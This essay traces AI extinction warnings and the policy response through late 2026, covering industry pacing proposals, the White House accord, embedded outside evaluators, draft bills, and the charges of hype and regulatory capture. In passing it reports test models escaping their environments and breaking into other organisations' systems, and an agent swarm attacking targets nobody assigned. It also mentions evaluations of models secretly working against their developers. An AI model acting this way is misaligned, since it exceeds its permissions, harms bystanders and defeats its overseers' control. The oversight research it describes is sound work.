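Officials can't check a forecast of extinction in time to act on it, so their response depends largely on who is making it and what they want done. Between October 2025 and December 2026, the warnings came increasingly from people building the systems, and some of their requests became quite specific. In one week of September 2026, the public, company heads and members of Congress were all talking about the danger. This makes the period a better test than any earlier one of whether attention leads to action.

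The first warnings came from outside the labs. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that are safe for people, so any group that built one with present methods would kill everyone, including itself. They wanted a treaty to stop anyone from trying to build one. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed it, along with more than 100,000 others.

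No head of a frontier company signed the statement, which called for outlawing what these companies were trying to build. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, but that one required nothing of them.

### A model too dangerous for general sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and restricted it to selected customers, because it could apparently get past the defences of banks, government agencies and large companies. Until then politicians had mostly heard warnings about future systems, but Anthropic said it had already built this one.

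*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on 16 April where members of a House oversight subcommittee discussed AI, and many of them were worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research because so little was known about how the models worked. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules, and imagined the house being on fire ten years later.

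Members also asked about sexual images made from a real person's likeness, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use. Fear of destruction evidently did not stop members from discussing present harms or hoping for investment. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factories to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

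### The June order and the export controls

In June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare concluded that the administration had created a licensing system in practice.

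The administration had promised to free AI companies from red tape, but it kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter never achieved anything comparable. The nearest precedent is Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Neither government had a law for stopping dangerous AI, so the Italian regulator used privacy law and the Commerce Department used trade law.

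The extinction warnings probably did not prompt this order. Export controls exist to protect national security, and a model that can break into banks threatens it whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. The timing also fits a security motive, since the order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and three months before the most prominent warning about extinction.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

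In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. It added that governments and companies might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

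The signatories asked for a means of slowing AI development, without asking any company to slow down or do anything else. That probably made it easier to sign, as the lack of content had in 2023, but the request also followed from the signatories' diagnosis. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that takes more precautions than its rivals becomes more likely to lose. Before slowing down, a team would need some way of knowing that the others had slowed down too, and no such system existed.

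The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They were senior but a small part of the industry, since OpenAI alone has more than twice as many employees as the statement had signatories. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The Center for AI Safety had the same reason for its one-sentence statement three years earlier. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

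That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had got out of the test environment and broken into other organisations' computers. On 10 August Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate open hearings at which the companies' chief executives would answer questions under oath. They raised concerns about mass unemployment as well as the break-ins, and said Congress had so far "completely failed to respond".

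### Ten days in September

By 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a law making the most advanced AI illegal. His demands were close to what the Superintelligence Statement had called for eleven months earlier.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story from the next day, put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported over 110 million views, a count that can include the same person more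 than once.

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on the same day. People who followed the news that week therefore saw both a warning about superhuman machines and a demonstration of superhuman mathematics, and we cannot separate their effects using view counts.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that by Friday 11 September members of the House were begging Johnson to keep the House in session and do something about AI. That week OpenAI also published a post by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, supporting mandatory national safety requirements. Lehane wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models advanced more slowly as a result.

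Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the same post he promised to match Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators, writing "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

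Coxon's thread may have determined the timing of these statements, but probably not their content. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Berkowitz suspected that the companies also wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not like.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's accident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet. His warning will have been wrong if nothing of the kind is possible by September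 2027.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the time, since models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the pause letter also called for using the time to develop regulators, audits and a system for tracking computing power, none of which required a powerful model to study. In July 2026 the employees were still complaining that the world lacked such tools.

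The plan had three steps, which Amodei thought could overlap:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. | Each company alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. | The companies and their governments |
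| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, despite the difficulty of checking compliance. | The United States, China and others |

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that a slowdown among democracies could last no longer than American companies' lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Aschenbrenner had likewise wanted America to build a lead so that it could use some of it for safety, but the two differ about when to start using it.

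The executives who endorsed the essay disagreed about who should check the companies, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk wanted to give a week or two with each new model to rivals, who have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said that a handful of companies must not control the process. Altman went further than the others on diplomacy and called for an agreement between the United States and China, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

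### Four refusals

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected within hours that rivals who did not share these concerns would catch up while America slowed down. Amodei had already accepted that premise by limiting the slowdown to the size of America's lead, so the two men mainly disagreed about how large the lead was and whether to give up some of it for safety. Sacks also dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, he would treat the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

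Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown because he thought each company already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He argued that a company that causes harm faces serious legal liability, so it will go at whatever speed safety requires. Liability discourages accidents that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody could sue. Zuckerberg's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement two months earlier and written that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for.

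Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all these companies, said a company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". That approach relies on customers, who mostly judge what they buy. The test models that broke into organisations that summer were not yet on sale, and the organisations were bystanders.

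President Trump's objection was more general. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, he regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. His refusal mattered most because Amodei had written that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Presumably this is because rivals who agree to hold back their products can violate competition law. The companies that wanted a joint slowdown were therefore waiting for help from a government that thought companies should look after themselves.

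### An empty House and a "morally binding" accord

The House recessed for the election despite pleas to stay. On 28 September, less than three weeks after a warning of extinction reached more than 100 million people, the Senate began its last week in session before the election. That day, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that neither Congress nor the president was likely to act on the warnings. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing addressed AI's effect on household electricity bills, and the article called it relatively toothless.

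The next day Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It isn't legally binding, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice-president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

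Meta and Nvidia could sign because the accord did not call for a slowdown. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks, who had spent the night of 12 September demanding that companies pace themselves, said they were now "accepting responsibility". The accord had no more legal force than the commitments on outside testing that Biden's White House had obtained in July 2023, but it mentions future laws or regulations, which leaves room for firmer rules.

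### The promise of outside evaluators

The executives' promise about evaluators was easier to check than anything else they said on 12 September. Huamani reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make embedded evaluators' work credible. They said that evaluators should keep full editorial control over what they publish, and that no frontier company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. They also said that companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

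On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture was an awkward fit because the two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients, which looks very much like other significant business. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will also pay Accenture, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

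The next appointment, of a team from METR, was more convincing. On 15 October, about five weeks after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. This sort of outside scrutiny produced METR's November finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the finding led some people in the field to call for new rules on recursive self-improvement.

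Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two organisations' roles, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares the terms of all four.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
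|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
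| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These are serious investigations by capable people, but the investigators work under restrictions that few employees face. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

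OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can look for records of the test or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If there are no records and OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them about the test. This is much better than saying nothing, though a bank supervisor could do much more.

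Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI did this without being forced to, but should also say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. If so, the vaguer accord gave the company a way to retreat from Altman's more exact pledge. By December, Anthropic had largely kept its word on evaluators and OpenAI had partly kept its own. For Google and xAI, the public record consists mostly of their leaders' endorsements and their signatures on the accord.

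### Did anyone slow down?

Releases did not become visibly less frequent. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and had reached version 6.2 by November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, and all four came after Hassabis had endorsed pacing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its review "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence".

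Release dates are a crude measure, though, because companies had probably begun training most of these models before September and could release small improvements often while holding back a large one. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast. A better measure would be how quickly the companies' best internal models improve. The only outside estimate of this, from METR, suggests acceleration at Anthropic.

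Altman's definition makes the question almost impossible to settle. He wrote that progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety precautions take time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could otherwise have gone, so no outcome could show that anyone broke this promise. The promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype have the same defect.

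In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains how good practices could spread without any law. When someone chooses a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

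Mowshowitz sees this admission as the weak point. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best practices are still inadequate, he thinks, the first race does not make up for the second. Events in September gave some support to both men. Altman copied the promise about evaluators within three hours, but labs kept releasing models at the same rate or faster.

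### The election and three bills

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control of them in January. Smith, Klaassen and Klonick report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that investors sold technology shares over the following days, erasing $2.5 trillion in market value. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result gives the Democrats little mandate to regulate it. The three expect tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but they don't expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

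By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer described that day as "the strongest AI bills yet". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
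- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model harms third parties in ways they did not intend. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Any of these would be stronger than Biden's order, under which a company could release a model that had failed its tests. The SAFE AI Act also comes close to making pacing compulsory, which hardly any politician had proposed before that summer. In his second essay, Amodei asked for similar measures, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and said that complying with it should not protect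 companies from lawsuits.

To become law, a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and the president had just said he was satisfied with self-policing. The proponents also think time is short. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, they would not start until July 2028. That is ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

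### China, Britain and the European Union

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. But the two governments found some agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit that month, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the move. A hotline may stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). Amodei's third step therefore stalled on the American side before anyone could find out whether China would take it.

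Britain responded with an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute. The money will probably improve the institute's measurements without giving it power to act on them.

The European Union already had a law under which the European Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover from August 2026, on a timetable that legislators adopted in 2024. The Commission therefore had this power before the events of September, though the alarm may make it more willing to use it. This is the clearest case of early attention helping slow institutions, because the rules that negotiators added in 2023 were in force by the time people wanted them.

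### What was binding by December

Most of the response was talk. The promises of 12 September, the roundtable, the letter to Johnson and the accord bind nobody. Two frontier companies did change their practice by letting outsiders work inside them and publish some of what they find. But OpenAI's arrangements run for weeks or months, and either company could decline to renew its arrangements. Congress has not passed the draft laws, which are stronger than anything it had considered before.

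Nearly all the binding rules predate the warnings. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European duties date from 2024. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. No legislature or regulator is known to have imposed a new legal duty on frontier developers because of what Coxon or Amodei wrote.

Twelve weeks is a short time for federal action. Biden's executive order came seven months after the pause letter, even though he was sympathetic and no election fell in between. A fairer reading of the autumn is that attention drew immediate responses from people who could offer statements or access, and led a few legislators to write bills, but did not overcome the president's opposition. If Congress passes one of those bills in 2027, the warnings will look far more effective than they do now.

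In June, officials took a frontier model off the market without needing a new law, under a system whose rules companies and voters can't read. The administration was still refusing to release information about the system in early November, according to The Information.

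## Autumn 2026: are the warnings a sales pitch?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, less than ten weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Critics had been saying since 2023 that AI companies profit from warnings about AI, and the timing gave them a striking example. Some think the warnings advertise the product. Others think the companies want rules that would keep out competitors, a separate charge that needs different evidence.

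### What criti-hype meant at first

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and Richard Seymour quotes that definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was criticizing outsiders, such as journalists, film-makers and professors, who believed companies' boasts and repeated them as warnings. For example, a social media company tells advertisers that it can change what people buy, and a critic then warns that it controls what people think. Neither checks how well the advertisements work. The warning supports the company's sales claim, and the critic gets readers or a research grant.

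Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings made a similar complaint about the people who build AI. That year, Nature's editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, inspired by Vinsel's essay, suggested that people who say a technology could ruin us all are usually selling something.

The meaning of "criti-hype" has changed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel used the word for gullible critics, but a company that exaggerates the danger of its own product may be deceiving people, which is a more serious accusation and harder to prove.

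### How a warning could sell AI

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives the clearest account of how warnings might work as a sales pitch. An investor can't inspect what a company's AI will do in five years. If the people building it say it could end humanity, she may conclude that it will be extremely powerful and therefore worth a great deal. Customers might reason the same way. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

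The sales-pitch argument is weakest where it assumes that making AI sound powerful makes it profitable. A warning about loss of control implies that the product may not do what customers ask, which gives them a reason not to let it read their email. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes were dangerous, presumably because they thought the danger would reduce sales. AI companies' advertisements don't seem to rely on fear either. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. His examples show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If the warnings help AI companies commercially, they probably do so by helping to sell shares to investors rather than subscriptions to customers.

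Most critics don't accuse the people giving the warnings of lying. Seymour writes in Jacobin that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm, or of Evan Hubinger, who supported him. Serazio thinks their warnings help to sell AI whether or not they intend it. Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, and that these men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the veteran AGI researcher Ben Goertzel also suspects self-deception. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect its opponents and regulators.

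Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If a sincere warning can still work as marketing, his sincerity doesn't rebut Serazio's argument. But in that case Serazio can't use anyone's motives as evidence either, and has to show that the warnings bring in money.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, think Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money so fast that they may need to slow down anyway, and that safety gives them a respectable reason to do so. This is almost the opposite of Serazio's account, in which the warnings attract money rather than disguise a shortage of it. Each account could be true of a different company. But a critic who holds both can explain either outcome of a planned share sale, taking a postponement as evidence that the company is short of cash and a sale that goes ahead as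 evidence that the warnings worked.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to protect its leading firms. In the 1980s, the economist Bruce Yandle described one way this happens, using a story about bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

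A company may welcome a rule that costs it money, because it can gain if the rule costs its rivals proportionately more. Suppose every developer has to pay $10 million a year for audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, and 20% for a start-up earning $50 million.

People had an obvious reason to suspect that the warnings were a sales pitch after Altman called in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. He replied on Twitter that week that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should leave weaker models alone. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's main AI research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free models. The critics had interests of their own. A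 licensing system might have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, and Marc Andreessen's firm, which invested in AI start-ups.

David Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser. He repeated it in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed. If the two companies did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also doubted that METR, the group that would be evaluating Anthropic, was independent of the company. If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another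 bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2026, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*).

The cartel charge, which Wimbish and Dayen make from the left, has some merit. Companies in a cartel agree to produce less so they can charge more. If the leading AI companies agreed to release new models less often, each could earn money from its existing models for longer and spend less on training the next ones. They would have this financial motive even if the slowdown also made everyone safer.

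But Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. A company that slows down alone may lose the race, so an executive who sincerely wanted a slowdown would want assurance that rivals were slowing down too, and might need the government's help to get it. An executive who wanted a cartel would ask for the same thing.

### What each charge predicts

Better tests come from asking what we should expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

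| | The warnings are marketing | The warnings are a bid for capture | The people giving them are sincerely alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mostly people with AI products or shares to sell | Mostly leading companies and people they pay | Also people with nothing to sell |
| What it costs them | Little, since they would stop if it hurt business | The cost of the rules, if rivals suffer more | Sometimes a job or a lot of money |
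| What rules they want | Vague or distant ones | Ones that small rivals can't afford | Ones that restrict the leading companies |
| How investors respond | They pay more after warnings | They pay more when strict rules look likely | No clear prediction |

### Who warns, and at what cost

Marketing cannot explain most of the early warnings. Yudkowsky gave them for two decades without an AI product to sell. Bengio and Russell are professors, and Hinton left Google before he spoke out. Bengio also seems unlikely to be promoting frontier companies, since he told the news site Transformer in October 2026 that people who prioritise safety should leave them.

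Some people who warn about AI gave up well-paid jobs. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take them back. People who leave sometimes gain fame, speaking fees or, in Aschenbrenner's case, an investment fund, but nobody could have counted on that when they left.

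The people who fund the warnings are harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to set up the Future of Life Institute, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round, and his foundation has funded much of the safety field, including the Center for AI Safety. Both men could therefore profit if public alarm helped Anthropic. But both organisations have acted against the company's interests, which makes it less likely that the investors were paying for advertising. The institute's pause letter would have stopped Anthropic from training a model better than GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety later organised the most prominent attack on the company.

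Executives have much more to sell, and their record of making sacrifices is mixed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". Postponing can be expensive, but Wimbish and Dayen may be right that the company's finances also played a part. In April, Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected customers because hackers might misuse it. This reduced sales, but restricting a product because it is dangerous can also make it more desirable.

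The marketing explanation fits poorly with what happened to Anthropic in June. A company that calls its product a threat to national security risks having officials believe it and restrict the product. Anthropic's public warning about Mythos may well have helped to bring about the government order that took its two best models off the market.

On the other hand, Anthropic dropped the promise that could have required its largest sacrifice. In 2023 it had promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but in February 2026 it abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause. That makes sense if a company believes that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead, and over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement that summer describing this pressure. But the promise had been valuable because it did not depend on what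 anyone else did, and without it outsiders lost the best available evidence that Anthropic would make a large sacrifice for safety.

### The rules Anthropic asked for

In October Politico published a draft federal safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is much more direct evidence of what the company wanted than guesses about its motives. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

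Using that power would have been difficult. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found two other serious weaknesses:

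- Evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits".
- Federal law would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the rival FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape from test environments, and automated AI research. But he concluded that it was much weaker overall, and arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

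*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino wrote that the thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He also said that some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new for the company to have turned into law. Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse the power, but he still thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

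Capture in the bootlegger's sense would involve expensive rules that only a large company could meet, but audits by evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap even for start-ups. Sacks still had a reasonable complaint about who would be covered. The draft would have classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, as frontier AI. Sacks wrote that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does catch smaller companies over time, because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

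Overall, the draft looks more like ordinary corporate self-protection than a plan to shut out competitors. The company had recently lost its best models to a sudden government order, and it wanted any future order to go through a court. It also wanted one federal law instead of several stricter state laws, but in his November essay Amodei called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Criticism from safety advocates may have changed his mind, or he may never have liked that part of the draft.

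Other companies' lobbying is also evidence against the capture explanation, though it hardly suggests that they were eager to restrict themselves. OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, and TIME reported the next month that the company had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047, although its cost threshold would have spared most start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the bill's weaker successor, SB 53, whose strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies usually supported regulation while it was distant and resisted it when a legislature had a text to vote on, which fits the marketing explanation better than the capture explanation.

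### What investors paid for

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that this was the largest initial public offering ever. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

Two months of headlines about extinction evidently did not frighten investors away, but it is much harder to show that the headlines attracted them. The two leading companies' revenue had grown faster than superforecasters expected, and AI was proving famous theorems, so investors had plenty of reasons to want the shares even if they had never read Coxon's thread. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares on 12 September, so there is no public share price that would show the effect of Amodei's essay that week.

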